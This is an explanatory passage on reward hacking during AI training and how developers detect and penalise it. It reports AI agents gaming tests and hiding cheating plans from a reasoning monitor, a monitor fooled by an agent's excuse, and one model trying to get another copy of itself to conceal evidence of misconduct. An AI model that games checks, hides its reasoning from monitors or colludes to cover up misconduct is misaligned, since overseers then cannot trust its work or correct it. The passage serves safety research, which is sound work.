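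A developer could keep a set of tests or human checks that never supply the training reward. If the reward rises while results on this held-out set stay flat, the model is probably exploiting the training test. Moya and colleagues prove that some outside information of this kind is necessary. Suppose a test accepts two kinds of answer, one right and one wrong. The answers, rewards and updates would be the same if the two were swapped, so no program can tell from the training record alone which kind it should discourage. The proof covers every possible assignment of right and wrong, whereas a person who can see that a program merely recognises its test already has the extra information.

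A small random sample of checks can reveal common exploits. If 5 per cent of passes are false, checking 100 passes will find at least one false pass with a probability of 99.4 per cent. If 1 per cent are false, the probability is 63 per cent. Correcting the training takes more than finding the exploits. Moya and colleagues use the checked answers to adjust each update, and in their language-model experiment this reversed a fall in correctness. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one at every tenth step was enough to turn a permanent plateau into a delay. Preventing collapse took a perfect check at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the phrase that fooled the faulty checker.

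### Penalties and concealment

Developers can also penalise the exploits they detect. Suppose a pass earns 1, a detected cheat earns −1, and an honest attempt succeeds 30 per cent of the time:

| Behaviour | Chance of detection | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | – | 0.30 |
| Obvious cheat | 90% | −0.80 |
| Subtle cheat | 10% | 0.80 |

Training will discourage the obvious cheat but favour the subtle one over honest work if the model ever finds it. With these rewards, a cheat stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 35 per cent. The monitors in *ImpossibleBench* caught 42 to 65 per cent of cheating on software tasks, but these averages include types that they usually missed. One monitor accepted an agent's explanation that it had broken the specification to keep the program compatible with older versions. A penalty based on that monitor could teach a model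 to give plausible excuses.

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed this kind of concealment in training. While an agent learned to solve coding tasks, a second model monitored its written reasoning, and the agent lost reward if the reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The penalty prevented some cheating, but the agent still cheated often and stopped writing about its plans, which made the monitor less useful.

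A penalty can also use the model's internal activations. Wu and colleagues found a pattern in a small model's activations that accompanied cheating, and gave less credit to attempts where the pattern was strong. Gupta and Joshi report that cheating fell from 99.9 to 24.9 per cent of attempts, and the share of programming problems the model really solved rose from 1.2 to 12.0 per cent. The experiment covered only one exploit, and a model might learn to cheat without producing the pattern.

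METR took some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. OpenAI had avoided training against the model's written reasoning, and it shared with METR incidents that its monitoring had caught, including an attempt to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misconduct. METR would be more worried if a later model showed far fewer faults, because training might have taught it to evade detection. METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests could not settle whether that had happened, since evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.
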